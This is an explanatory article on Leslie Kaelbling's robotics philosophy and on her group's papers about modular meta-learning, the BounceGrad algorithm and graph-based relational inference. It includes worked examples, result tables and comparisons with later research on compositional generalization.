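# Leslie Kaelbling's work on modular meta-learning and meta-learned curiosity

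## Learning to learn, and Kaelbling's case for building structure into robots

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which a system trains on many related problems so that it can learn a new one quickly or from little data. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist and professor of computer science at MIT, came to it with the goal of building general-purpose robots whose behavior is indistinguishable from a person's. Between 2018 and 2020, she published three papers on the subject with Tomás Lozano-Pérez, her long-standing collaborator at MIT, and their student Ferran Alet, who was the first author of all three.

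*Modular meta-learning* (Alet, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2018), presented at the Conference on Robot Learning, describes a way to train small neural networks so that a search can recombine them for each new problem. The three worked with Erica Weng to apply the same idea in *Neural Relational Inference with Fast Modular Meta-learning* (Alet, Weng and colleagues, 2023), inferring which objects in a moving system act on which others. They presented that paper at NeurIPS in 2019 and posted it online in 2023. In *Meta-Learning Curiosity Algorithms* (Alet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020), an ICLR paper, Alet, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling worked with Martin Schneider to search for whole programs that make a learning agent explore.

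### From one task to many

A neural network is a formula containing many adjustable numbers, its weights. To train one, an engineer picks a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the right answers, and then runs gradient descent. This procedure computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves every weight a little way downhill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

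Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\alpha$ for the step size. Suppose a toy network has a single weight $w$ and predicts $wx$, and its only training example pairs $x = 2$ with the target 6. At $w = 1$, the prediction is 2, the squared error is 16 and the slope is −16. With a step size of 0.05, $w$ rises to 1.8 and the squared error drops to 5.76. Further steps bring $w$ closer to 3.

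Reinforcement learning deals with problems where nobody can supply the right answers. An agent observes the state of its world, acts and receives a reward, which is often zero for long stretches. It has to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. In *Doing for robots what nature did for us*, a seminar talk at MIT, Kaelbling (2020) explained why she wrote her PhD thesis on this. Her first job, at the research institute SRI, was to get a robot down a hallway using terrible sonar sensors. For weeks she watched the robot crash and revised its program. Eventually it worked, but Kaelbling was the one who had learned to navigate by sonar, and she decided that next time the robot should do the learning.

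Either kind of training ordinarily yields a system that is good at one thing. Meta-learning starts from a distribution over tasks, which is a source of related problems. For example, the tasks could be curves of the form $\sin(ax + b)$, where each choice of $a$ and $b$ gives one task with its own training points and test points. A learner with no experience of such curves needs many points to fit a new one, but a learner that has already trained on hundreds of them might need only a handful, because it has learned that they are waves. Training one ordinary network on the pooled points from all the curves does not achieve this, because the same $x$ has a different correct output on each curve and the network can only learn a compromise between them.

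The training has two levels. In the relational inference paper, Alet and colleagues explain that ordinary supervised training produces a function, while meta-training produces an algorithm that takes a small training set and returns a function. Meta-training is the phase with many tasks. In the meta-test phase, the system is given a new task and has only that task's few examples to learn from.

### Adjusting weights or rearranging parts

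Kaelbling's group defined its approach against a method from the year before the first paper. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed to learn a good set of starting weights. Their method, MAML, draws a batch of tasks and, for each task $i$, takes one or a few gradient steps from the shared starting weights $\theta$ on a small number of examples. That gives adapted weights $\theta'_i$. It then measures how well the adapted network does on fresh examples from the same task, and moves $\theta$ so that the total of these losses falls:

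$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta'_i), \qquad \theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$$

The method scores the starting weights by how well the network performs after a gradient step, not before it. This means taking a gradient through a gradient, which requires extra computation. The method does not depend on the network's architecture, so Finn and colleagues could apply it to regression, image classification and reinforcement learning.

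MAML gives every new task the same network with somewhat different numbers in it. In their 2018 paper Alet and colleagues wanted to leave the numbers alone. Meta-training gives them a library of small networks, or modules, with weights $\Theta$. On a new task those weights stay fixed, and the learner looks for the structure $S$, the choice of modules and the connections among them, that best fits the few examples available:

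$$S^* = \arg\min_{S} L(S, \Theta, D_{\text{train}})$$

Chains of two modules drawn from a set of twenty give 400 different functions, and recording the chosen one takes a couple of integers, whereas MAML would store a full set of weights. Kaelbling and her coauthors hope this will let a system handle new tasks by combining known parts in new ways, which they call combinatorial generalization. They compare it to the way a speaker builds endless sentences from a fixed stock of words.

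One drawback of recombining modules is that the choice between them is discrete, so it requires some kind of search rather than gradient descent. The group's algorithm, BounceGrad, alternates such a search with gradient descent on the modules. Recombination is also weak where exact numbers matter. On the sine curves, MAML beat pure recombination, and a hybrid of the two beat both.

The group had a further reason to transfer something besides weights when it studied exploration in reinforcement learning, because the weights of a network that processes images do not fit a network that processes joint angles. A program can specify "a network that takes in the state" and let the network's size and type depend on the environment, so in 2020 Alet and colleagues could target tasks with quite different inputs and outputs.

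These methods all need some structure to start from. In the 2018 paper, a person decides beforehand whether the modules form a sum, a chain or a weighted vote, which takes a few lines of code. A search then chooses which module fills each slot, and gradient descent sets the modules' weights. In her public talks, Kaelbling keeps returning to the question of how much a person should decide beforehand.

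### The robot factory

Kaelbling gave the fullest version of the argument of those years in the MIT seminar, on 4 February 2020. Her running example is a robot that can make tea in any kitchen in the world. She asked the audience to think of her as a factory that makes robots (people at an earlier talk had thought she meant factory robots). Before a robot ships, the factory has to put some program $\pi$ in its head. Whatever the program is, its job is to turn the history of everything the robot has observed and done into the next action. The factory does not know which home the robot will go to, only, at best, a distribution over homes. So it should choose the program that performs best in expectation:

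$$\max_\pi \sum_{w} V(\pi, w)\, P(w)$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability of ending up in world $w$ and $V(\pi, w)$ is how well the program does there. A robot that welds one model of car faces hardly any variation, and engineers can write it a very specific program. A household robot faces a great deal, and will have to learn some things on site. When someone in the audience asked about worst cases, Kaelbling agreed that a more cautious measure than the plain average might be better, since a robot should not burn down one house in exchange for doing really well in another.

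Kaelbling likes this formulation because it takes the "religious arguments" out of AI. Given the distribution, there is a best program, and that program determines how much the robot should learn, reason, or have built in. But nobody can write down $P(w)$ for all the kitchens in the world, as Kaelbling acknowledged, and the formula doesn't show how to find the best program. An engineer who believes in learning everything from data could accept the whole formulation. The dispute then becomes one about how the factory should find the program, as Kaelbling wanted.

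Kaelbling considered four ways to produce a robot's program and was satisfied with none of them. Engineers could write it by hand, but she thought they were not clever enough. In a lecture that the University of Oxford (2019) recorded a year earlier, she gave the example of face recognition, where very smart people tried for years to write the rules and failed, then succeeded by writing programs that learned. The robot could instead learn everything after delivery, but then a new robot asked to make tea would wreck the kitchen. Copying the human brain would require solving a hard problem in biology first, and the robot's niche may differ from ours. Re-running evolution in the factory might work, but perhaps not in our lifetimes.

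That leaves a mixture of approaches, and Kaelbling decides where each belongs by separating learning "in the factory" from learning "in the wild". Mistakes in the wild have real consequences, so a robot learning there should be judged by its total reward from the start, including any collisions. In the factory, engineers have a simulator, where crashes hurt nobody. Reinforcement learning then works like a compiler that turns a simulator into a policy, and the a relevant measure is computing time. She complained that most reinforcement learning papers belong to the factory setting but plot their results against the number of interactions with the world, which suits neither setting.

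At Oxford, Kaelbling herself connected meta-learning to this picture, saying that the factory should run a learning process to produce a robot that learns well once it arrives. Meta-training happens in the factory and meta-testing in the customer's kitchen. If tasks replace homes in the formula, it becomes the kind of average that MAML and the three joint papers optimize.

### What to build in

Kaelbling's example of how to combine design with learning is convolution, a standard technique in image-processing networks. A convolutional layer slides the same small filter over every part of the picture. Engineers build in the sliding because an edge looks the same wherever it appears, and training finds the numbers in the filter. Almost everyone now accepts this piece of built-in knowledge, and Kaelbling pointed out at Oxford that this includes the people who say building things in is a mistake.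 She would like to find perhaps ten more such techniques. Her candidates include reasoning forward and backward with models of the world, treating the robot as a jointed body in space, and describing situations in terms of objects.

The people she was answering have a serious argument that a wrong assumption, once built in, limits what the robot can ever achieve. Kaelbling conceded this at Oxford and said engineers have to take the risk, as parents do, because a method with no assumptions would take too long. In the MIT talk, she showed a slide from 1995 and said, "I still believe that." The slide described a big pile of circuitry that learns to be intelligent as a romantic and unattainable ideal, and proposed "lots of structure and many small circumscribed learning problems" instead.

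She also wanted the learning to be modular and incremental, so that a robot could add a skill such as pouring tea without disturbing or having to relearn the skills it already had, such as picking things up. Her evidence came from a robot system that she and Lozano-Pérez had programmed by hand, with no learning in it. It worked well enough to give her faith in the "bones" of the design, but the constant tweaking was unsustainable, so the group began replacing hand-written models with learned ones. In a few dozen trials, the robot learned the conditions under which pouring succeeds. When a bowl was out of comfortable reach, it then slid the bowl closer with one hand and poured with the other, a sequence nobody had programmed. This was the kind of recombination she was arguing for, though an engineer had still chosen which variables the pouring model should consider.

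The record only partly supports reading the joint papers as the technical half of these talks. The MIT talk mentions meta-learning once, in a list of useful techniques beside transfer learning, and presents none of the three papers. The Oxford lecture talks a good deal about meta-learning in the factory but doesn't present them either. A few months after the MIT seminar, Kaelbling (2020) gave an invited talk, *Doing for Our Robots What Nature Did For Us*, at the same ICLR conference that published the curiosity paper. The papers claim much less than the talks do. The 2018 paper reports better predictions from few examples on particular data sets. Its conclusion calls combinatorial generalization a promising route to learning continually without forgetting, which sounds much like Kaelbling's wish, but none of its experiments adds skills over time.

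### The argument after large models

By 2025 the success of large models trained on huge amounts of data had made the case for less design much stronger. That May a robotics conference in Atlanta closed with a debate on whether "data will solve robotics and automation", and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* lists Kaelbling among the six speakers. Her considered answer is in a book chapter, *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots* (Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2025), which restates the factory formula and arranges the possible methods between two poles, "design" and "evolution".

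Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez concede to the evolution side that learned policies run fast and substantially outperform engineered ones at walking and dexterous handling. But they object that a household robot has to cope with any combination of objects, over long chains of actions, with much of the scene hidden in drawers and other rooms, and that a policy would need impossible amounts of experience to store an answer to all of it in advance. They would rather learn separate modules and let the robot plan with them when a problem arises. They admit that this makes the robot slower to decide, and propose storing the solutions to common problems as quick habits.

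This design includes large pretrained models. A language model can suggest where the tea might be or what steps a job involves, and the robot then uses its own model of the world to check, repair or reject the suggestion. Woods (2025) describes a small-scale example in *The Long Horizon of Robotics with MIT CSAIL Professor Leslie Kaelbling*. A student asked ChatGPT for the steps to make soup, and the robot's planner turned them into actions the robot could carry out in a model kitchen. Kaelbling told Woods that she doubted any single method would solve the whole problem.

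Kaelbling's view on built-in structure has barely changed. In May 2026 she told an interviewer (Sciascia, 2026, *The role of rationality in modern robotics*) that engineers should build in structural facts that hold throughout our world and let robots learn the details. Her first example was again convolution. In the abstract of her October 2026 lecture for Rhine-Main Universities' *CS Distinguished Lecture Series* (2026), she argues for robots with explicit beliefs, explicit goals and explicit reasoning. Her emphasis has shifted, however. Meta-learning framed her whole account at Oxford in 2019, but in the 2025 chapter it appears near the end, as a way to reduce the computation that planning needs. She has also grown impatient with treating learning and reasoning as opposites, since a robot can reason with models it has learned.

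Kaelbling's claim that unstructured learning will not scale to a whole household is still a forecast about how much data it would need, and large models could prove it wrong. She gave Sciascia a way to test this: if each new ability takes about as much additional data as the one before, the system is not really generalizing. A large model that needed less and less data for each new skill would pass, which would weaken her case. Modular systems face the same test, and Kaelbling said they can pass only if the robot has already learned the parts that the new problem requires.

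## Modular meta-learning: searching for combinations of trained networks

Before a robot can recombine known parts, it has to learn them, usually without being told what they are. Alet and colleagues worked on this problem in 2018. Other groups had already trained neural modules that a program could rearrange, but mostly for inputs that suggest the right arrangement. For example, the question "what color is the cube left of the ball?" more or less contains the steps for answering it. A few dozen recorded pushes of an unfamiliar object don't suggest an arrangement, so the learner has to search for one.

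### Modules, structures and what training optimizes

Call the modules in the library $f_1, \dots, f_k$ and their weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$, which together make up $\Theta$. A person chooses the number of modules, their layer sizes and a composition scheme. The scheme fixes the set $\mathbb{S}$ of allowed structures and the small changes by which a search can move from one structure to another. The main schemes are:

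- a single module, $h(x) = f_i(x)$
- a sum, $h(x) = f_i(x) + f_j(x)$
- a composition, $h(x) = f_i(f_j(x))$, in which one module processes the output of another
- an attention-weighted ensemble, $h(x) = \sum_l w_l(x)\, g_{j_l}(x)$, where $w_l(x) = e^{f_{i_l}(x)} / \sum_{l'} e^{f_{i_{l'}}(x)}$

In the ensemble, each $g$ module makes a prediction and the $f$ modules weight the predictions based on the input. One predictor could dominate when the robot pushes a corner and another when it pushes a flat side. Alet and colleagues also propose trees of modules that the search could grow or prune, but their experiments don't include any.

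Write $e(D, S, \Theta)$ for the total loss of an assembled network on data $D$. On a new task the learner picks the structure with the lowest $e$ on the training examples, so meta-training has to find weights for which that choice turns out well on each of the $m$ training tasks:

$$J(\Theta) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} e\Big(D_j^{\text{test}},\ \arg\min_{S \in \mathbb{S}} e(D_j^{\text{train}}, S, \Theta),\ \Theta\Big)$$

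The method chooses a structure using one set of examples and computes the score on another, so a library gets no credit for structures that fit a few points by luck.

### BounceGrad

Finding a structure for each task would just be a search if good modules already existed, and gradient descent could train the modules if the right structures were known. Training starts with neither, which Alet and colleagues call a chicken-and-egg problem.

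A greedy remedy, which repeatedly gives each task its best current structure and then trains the modules a little, can leave some modules untrained. Suppose the targets for four tasks are the constants 1, 1, 5 and 5, and the library has two modules that can only output a constant, starting at 0 and −10. The module at 0 is closer to every target, so the greedy method assigns all four tasks to it, and gradient descent moves it to 3, the best compromise. The other module never receives a gradient and stays at −10, although modules at 1 and 5 would have fit every target perfectly.

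BounceGrad gets around this with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse solution. It starts from random weights and a random structure for each task, then repeats these steps:

1. For each task, propose a random change to the structure, such as swapping one module for another, and measure the error on the task's training examples before ($v$) and after ($v'$).
2. Accept the change if the error falls. If it doesn't, accept anyway with probability $\exp((v - v')/T)$, where $T$ is the temperature.
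3. For each task, compute the gradient through its current structure on one of the task's held-out examples. Add up the gradients and move all the weights one step.
4. Lower $T$ slightly.

Suppose a change would raise the error from 10 to 12. The search accepts it with probability $e^{-1}$, about 0.37, at $T = 2$, and with probability $e^{-4}$, about 0.02, at $T = 0.5$. Early in training, when the temperature is high, the search therefore keeps trying modules that raise the error, and those modules receive gradients. In the toy case, the module at −10 would be assigned some tasks and start moving toward their targets. Modules tend to be general at high temperatures and specialize as the temperature falls.

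In effect, the algorithm replaces the single best structure in $J$ with an average over the structures that annealing visits at temperature $T$:

$$\hat{J}(\Theta, T) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}_{S \sim \text{MC}(T)}\ e(D_j^{\text{test}}, S, \Theta)$$

Here $\text{MC}(T)$ is the random walk over structures for task $j$. The average changes more smoothly with the weights than the minimum does, which removes some of the bad local optima. As $T$ approaches zero, $\hat{J}$ approaches $J$.

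On a new task, only the simulated annealing runs. It will eventually find the best structure if it cools slowly enough, but the schedule in these experiments is too fast to guarantee that. The search took at most ten seconds. Its proposals are unguided, and the group's next paper replaced them with learned ones.

A second algorithm, MOMA (for "modular MAML"), also lets the weights move. It scores each structure by its error after one or a few gradient steps on the task's examples:

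$$e_{\text{MAML}}(D, S, \Theta) = e\big(D, S,\ \Theta - \eta \nabla_\Theta e(D, S, \Theta)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. After choosing a structure for a new task, MOMA takes a few more gradient steps. It therefore gives up one of BounceGrad's advantages, which is that BounceGrad has no gradient steps nested inside its training loop and trained about four times faster than MAML.

### Recovering hidden functions

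The clearest experiment uses 16 hidden functions, including absolute value, square, floor, tanh and a sine wave, all scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Each task is the sum of two of these functions, which gives 256 ordered pairs, and meta-training uses 230 of them. The learner has 20 modules and the sum scheme, and it receives points only from the sums, not from the individual hidden functions.

Alet and colleagues standardized the targets and multiplied the mean squared error by 100, so always guessing the average would score about 100. Given 16 points from a new sum, BounceGrad had an error of 0.4, against 8.0 for MAML and 31.9 for a single network trained on the pooled data. Most of the 20 modules had also become near-copies of the hidden functions. Thirteen matched one function each, two both matched the absolute value, one matched two similar functions (a cube root and an arctangent),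 and four were useless. The only noticeably poor fit was to the sinc function near zero.

The test set may overlap with the training set, because addition ignores order and the 256 pairs of functions yield only 136 different sums. The 230 training tasks were chosen at random, and the paper doesn't mention keeping mirrored pairs together. If they weren't kept together, about 85% of the held-out sums would also have occurred in training with the functions in reverse order. MAML would have had the same help, so this can't easily explain BounceGrad's lead. The recovered modules are better evidence than the test score, since a library with accurate copies of all 16 functions can express any sum of two. However, the composition scheme was given in advance, so the learner didn't have to discover that the tasks were sums.

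### The other results

Outside this domain the results are closer, and BounceGrad does worse in some comparisons. The table lists the errors from all of Alet and colleagues' experiments, where lower is better. They estimate the statistical variability at between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the domain.

| Tasks | Scheme | Pooled | MAML | BounceGrad | MOMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves | composition | 98.1 | 26.5 | 32.5 | 19.8 |
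| Sums, 1–4 points | sum | 32.7 | 19.7 | 12.8 | 18.0 |
| Sums, 16 points | sum | 31.9 | 8.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pushing, known objects | attention | 21.5 | 18.5 | 16.7 | 14.9 |
| Pushing, new objects | attention | 18.4 | 16.9 | 17.1 | 17.0 |
| Motion capture, known actions | parallel modules | 35.7 | 35.5 | 32.2 | 31.9 |
| Motion capture, new actions | parallel modules | 79.5 | 77.7 | 77.0 | 73.8 |

BounceGrad does worse than MAML on sine waves because the frequency and phase vary continuously, and no fixed library of modules can contain every value. MOMA's gradient steps help there, but MOMA does much worse than BounceGrad when only one to four points from a sum of functions are available. Presumably so few points are enough to pick a structure but not to tune weights.

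The pushing data come from a real robot hand pushing 11 objects across 4 surfaces. The network takes seven numbers describing the object's pose and the pusher's position and velocity, and predicts how the object will move and turn. When the object and surface had appeared in meta-training, both modular methods beat MAML. When the object was new, all three methods tied. The result on new objects matters more for Kaelbling's purposes, because a household robot will constantly meet objects it has never pushed.

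In the motion-capture data, 12 people perform 11 actions, and the network predicts a skeleton's next pose from the previous three. All structures share a first layer, and the search picks one of three modules for each arm, each leg and the torso, which gives 243 combinations. BounceGrad outperforms MAML on known actions performed by a new person, where MAML barely improves on the pooled network. On new actions, BounceGrad ties with MAML and MOMA does better, but MOMA's error of 73.8 is still not far from the error of guessing the average.

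The comparison partly allowed for size by giving MAML and the pooled network about ten times as many parameters as the modular methods, or four times as many for motion capture. These ratios make sense only if they count the modules in one assembled network rather than the whole library. Going by the layer sizes in the appendix, the 20 modules for sines and sums have about 3,700 weights, close to the 4,350 in MAML's network. For pushing, the library is roughly three times the size of MAML's network. BounceGrad trained for twice as many passes as MAML on the two robotics data sets, though the authors checked that every method had converged.

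### Reading and checking the modules

Because tasks share modules, a person can see which tasks the learner has treated alike. In the pushing data, Alet and colleagues found that ellipses shared modules with ellipses and triangles with triangles, while the surface made no visible difference, as the physics of slow pushing would predict. In motion capture, similar actions shared modules, and different people performing the same action did not need different ones. These groupings are useful information about the data, found without labels for shape or action, but they do not explain a prediction. Nobody identified what an individual module computes except in the sums, where the true functions were available for comparison.

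The claim about verification is that engineers could test each module thoroughly in advance and then check new combinations with less work, but no experiment tests this. It would save work only if the properties they care about still hold when the modules are combined. In $f_i(f_j(x))$, $f_j$ may produce values on which nobody tested $f_i$. MOMA makes this harder because it changes the modules after the engineers have checked them.

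### Choosing modules for a robot planner

The group came closest to a working robot with a simulated arm that moves objects from one table to another. In *Learning Quickly to Plan Quickly Using Modular Meta-Learning*, Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018) started with a planner that can work out the order of actions but needs numbers for each one, such as exactly where to grip a bowl. They trained small networks, called "specializers", to supply those numbers. For unfamiliar object shapes, the robot could either choose one trained specializer per action and leave its weights unchanged, as in BounceGrad, or tune the weights, as in MAML.

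With three, five and seven objects, choosing among fixed modules solved 100, 72 and 54% of the test problems within 30 seconds. Tuning the weights solved 100, 88 and 76%, and hand-written rules solved 68, 44 and 18%. Both learned methods beat the hand-written rules by a wide margin, and tuning's lead over choosing grew with the number of objects. For seven objects, tuning took 12.3 hours of training and choosing took 2.1 hours.

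### When can a learner find the hidden parts?

The sum experiment shows that a learner can recover hidden functions from their combinations, but not when to expect it. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, worked out conditions for a related system. A "teacher" network builds each task by adding up a few of its hidden weight matrices, and a "student" of the same form sees only the resulting inputs and outputs. With unlimited data per task, a student that fits its training tasks perfectly will also solve every new combination, provided that:

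- every hidden module appears in some training task
- the tasks link the modules together, so that no group of modules appears only among itself
- the student is not larger than the teacher

Suppose a student trains on six modules in the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6. It has trained on modules 1 and 6 separately but will probably fail on the pair 1–6, because it can encode modules 1 to 3 in a way that doesn't fit with its encoding of 4 to 6. Adding the pair 3–4 links the two groups and solves the problem. The size condition rules out a student that uses one module for each task and learns nothing about what the tasks share. The number of training tasks needed grows linearly with the number of modules, even though the number of combinations grows exponentially.

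By these standards, 230 pairs of 16 functions, with 20 modules to learn them, was an easy case. The theorem doesn't strictly cover BounceGrad, which combines whole networks instead of adding weights. But it suggests that BounceGrad could struggle on a new object if the training objects didn't involve all the parts that the new one requires. In experiments with limited data, Schug and colleagues found that modular students solved new combinations and MAML did not. The modular students also failed when each training task used only one module, so that nothing linked the modules.

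Later work has also changed the search method. Bakermans, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Meta-Learning Through Probabilistic Task Inference*, describe the 2018 method as the closest in spirit to their own. They add a gating network that learns which modules tend to follow which, and for how long. On a new task, the system keeps many candidate sequences and drops those that the feedback contradicts. It inferred new sequences of three operations from a single example, even when feedback arrived at only a few time steps. Bakermans and colleagues say this approach needs far less data than annealing, but they compared it only with ordinary recurrent networks and a version without the gating network, not with BounceGrad. A person still sets the number of modules, and training the gate and the modules together runs into the same chicken-and-egg problem.

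### Explicit modules against scale

In a later paper, *Compositional Generative Modeling*, Du and Kaelbling (2024) argue for assembling large systems from smaller models rather than relying on a large network to learn such parts by itself, mainly because it saves data. Learning how four variables vary together, with $K$ possible values each, takes on the order of $K^4$ samples. If two of the variables are independent of the other two, separate models need only about $K^2$. For $K = 10$, that is roughly a hundred samples instead of ten thousand. They acknowledge that someone has to know which variables are independent, unless the system can discover it.

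Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, cite that paper as one whose position they challenge. They trained plain fully connected networks on tasks built from hidden modules, much like those in the theory above, and held out some combinations. With enough tasks and a large enough network, the plain networks explained at least 95% of the variance on unseen combinations of up to three of 16 modules. This held even when the task was described only by a set of examples. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible combinations. They also proved that a network whose size grows only linearly with the number of modules can represent all the combinations, but they did not prove that gradient descent will find it.

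This weakens the claim that generalizing to new combinations requires explicit modules. It weakens the argument about data less, since Redhardt and colleagues agree that built-in structure makes learning more data-efficient. Their plain networks also depended on training tasks that covered and linked the modules, which the researchers could guarantee only with synthetic data. More data of the same kind may not help. In image recognition, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that accuracy dropped by 27 to 95% on unseen combinations of concepts, and that greater variety in the training data, rather than greater quantity, reduced the gap.

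Building in modules doesn't guarantee success. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) describes a modular method that beat both an ordinary network and a standard modular network on a sine-wave task and on composite images. It differed from the standard modular network in using a rule to find the right modules before the main training began.

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, which use the architecture behind large language models, to apply sequences of operations such as sorting and filtering to strings of letters. Models that learned only from final answers often seemed to handle new sequences, but many of those sequences had the same overall effect as one in the training set, much as $f + g$ equals $g + f$. Without such overlaps, accuracy fell to nearly zero. Models that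 also learned from the intermediate results did far better, as long as each operation had appeared in similar positions and alongside similar operations during training.

Intermediate results show the learner where one operation ends and the next begins, so they also supply structure, through the data. BounceGrad is not given these results and has to learn its own, guided only by the composition scheme. Architecture can help too. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites work in which transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly did generalize to new combinations and longer chains of reasoning. Reusing layers is a modest design choice, closer to convolution than to a library of modules. For a robot that has to gather its own experience, the choice among these kinds of help depends largely on which one works without a demonstration of every useful pairing.

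## Inferring how objects interact by searching over graphs

The largest structures in the 2018 experiments combined six modules. A scene full of interacting objects needs many more, because every object may act on every other. In the relational inference paper, Alet and colleagues applied modular meta-learning to scenes in which five particles move around a box for 50 time steps. In one data set, springs join about half of the pairs. In the other, every particle has a positive or negative charge and attracts or repels the others. The learner receives the particles' positions and velocities but no information about the springs or charges. It has to infer which particles interact and how, and then predict the next ten steps. Each scene is a separate task, but the laws of motion are the same in all of them, so the learner can reuse its modules and only has to find the new pattern of interactions.

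### One step of message passing

A graph neural network represents objects as nodes and their possible influences on each other as directed edges. Here every edge holds a module chosen from a small library, and all the nodes share one further module. At time $t$, the module on the edge from $i$ to $j$ computes a message from the states of the two particles:

$$\mu_{ij}^t = m_{S_{ij}}(s_i^t, s_j^t)$$

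where $S_{ij}$ is the module that the structure $S$ assigns to that edge. Each node adds up its incoming messages, and the node module turns the sum into a change of state:

$$s_j^{t+1} = s_j^t + m_{\text{node}}\Big(s_j^t,\ \sum_{i \neq j} \mu_{ij}^t\Big)$$

Suppose particles A, B and C sit on a line at 0, 1 and −2, and an "attract" module returns a pull of one over the squared distance. If B and C both attract A, the messages are +1 and −0.25, so the net pull on A is 0.75 to the right. If C repels A instead, the sum is 1.25. A learner can therefore tell the two graphs apart by comparing predicted with observed motion. In the experiments, the modules start with random weights rather than a built-in force law, and gradient descent adjusts the weights until repeated steps reproduce the trajectories.

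### Predicting each edge separately

The problem and both data sets come from Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues (2018), who solved the problem without a search in *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems*. Their method trains two networks together as a variational autoencoder. The encoder takes the trajectories as input and outputs a probability for each type of interaction on every edge. The decoder samples a graph from these probabilities and runs message passing on it to predict the motion. Sampling a discrete type would block the gradient, so the method uses a smooth blend of the types during training. It needs no edge labels because better graphs produce better predictions.

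Interactions have little effect on a particle's motion over a single time step, so a decoder could ignore the graph and still predict the next step almost as accurately. Kipf and colleagues addressed this problem by making the decoder predict ten steps ahead from its own outputs and by giving each edge type its own network.

Once trained, the encoder can infer the graph of a new scene in one pass. It uses all the trajectories, but it outputs a separate probability for each edge, so the output cannot represent that a choice for one edge rules out a choice for another.

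### Which combinations of edges are possible

Alet and colleagues illustrate the problem with two variables, A and B. Given the data, there is a 40% chance that A causes B and a 60% chance that B causes A, but not both. A method that treats the edges as independent gives a probability of 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, to a graph with both edges, when the correct probability is zero. It gives another 24% to a graph with neither edge, so almost half the graphs it draws are impossible.

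In the charged-particle scenes, nearly all graphs are impossible. Five particles have 20 directed edges, so two edge types give $2^{20}$ graphs, about a million. But there are only $2^5 = 32$ ways to assign the charges, and reversing every charge leaves the forces unchanged, so only 16 graphs can occur. Neither method has this constraint built in.

Choosing the most likely type for each edge separately can produce an impossible graph. For example, the data might show that one of three charged particles has the opposite charge from the other two, but not which one. Each pair then has a two-thirds chance of attracting, so choosing the most likely type for each makes all three pairs attract, which no assignment of charges can produce.

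BounceGrad's simulated annealing scores each graph as a whole by how well it predicts the observed motion, so it can reject a combination of edges that each look plausible on their own. The drawback is the number of possible graphs, since ten particles have 90 directed edges, which can be labeled in about $10^{27}$ ways.

### Making the search faster

Most of the 2018 search's random changes would fail in a scene of particles, so Alet and colleagues trained a proposal function to suggest changes. This function is a network with the same design as Kipf's encoder. The search picks a random particle, and the proposal function supplies new modules for all the edges into it. These edges jointly determine how the particle moves, so correcting only one may make the prediction worse. Annealing then accepts or rejects the whole change.

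The learner doesn't have the true graphs, so it trains the proposal function on the graphs that the search currently holds for the training scenes. As those graphs improve, the proposals improve too, which speeds up the search. Alet and colleagues compare this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, in which a fast network learns from the results of a slower tree search.

The other speedup is batching. Modular meta-learning doesn't change the modules' weights when it adapts to a task, so many scenes can share them. The program treats the scenes as disconnected pieces of one large graph and processes them in parallel on a GPU. MAML can't do this so easily, because each task has its own weights after adaptation. According to Alet and colleagues, batching made training and evaluation about ten times faster.

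With both changes, the group went from a few hundred tasks to 50,000, and from structures of 6 modules to 20. The paper's abstract describes this as a two-order-of-magnitude increase in problem size, while its conclusion describes it as "one or two".

### How much the search improved

The table compares the methods' mean squared errors ten steps ahead on the two data sets. Errors are in millionths for springs and thousandths for charges.

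| Method | Springs, error | Charges, error | Springs, edges correct | Charges, edges correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edge type for all pairs | 1,640 | 3.78 | – | – |
| Kipf and colleagues | 3.29 | 3.21 | 99.9% | 82.1% |
| Modular meta-learning | 3.25 | 3.11 | 99.9% | 88.4% |
| Decoder given the true graph | 0.0013 | 3.03 | – | – |
| Encoder trained on true labels | – | – | 99.9% | 95.0% |

The search clearly improves accuracy only on the edges between charged particles. It gets an average of 2.3 of the 20 edges wrong in each scene, compared with 3.6 for Kipf's method. That closes about half the gap to an encoder trained on the right answers. The 95.0% accuracy is a ceiling for that encoder, which chooses each edge separately, so a joint search could in principle exceed it.

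Inferring the edges more accurately barely affects the predictions. As Kipf and colleagues had already explained, distant charges exert weak forces, so getting one of them wrong changes the motion very little. Even a model given the true graph has an error only 6% below that of Kipf's method.

Alet and colleagues also varied the number of training scenes and found that their method needed about a fifth to a third as much data for the same edge accuracy. They attribute this to the search, which tests each candidate graph by running a model whose laws stay the same over time. An encoder instead has to learn from examples how to infer a graph from a trajectory. However, the search needs more computation for every new scene.

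These results are weaker evidence for combinatorial generalization than the size of the search space suggests. If the 50,000 training scenes contain only 16 possible patterns of charges, each pattern appears about 3,000 times. Springs act in both directions, so five particles allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ patterns of springs, and each appears about 49 times. With the full training set, the test scenes had new trajectories but almost certainly no new graphs, so the experiment measures how well a learner recognizes a familiar graph from a short observation.

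### A particle nobody observed

Because the search uses a model of the scene, it can also check whether something is missing from it. Alet and colleagues cite the discovery of Neptune, whose position astronomers worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In their test, they hid one of five particles connected by springs and had the program find its path from the motion of the other four.

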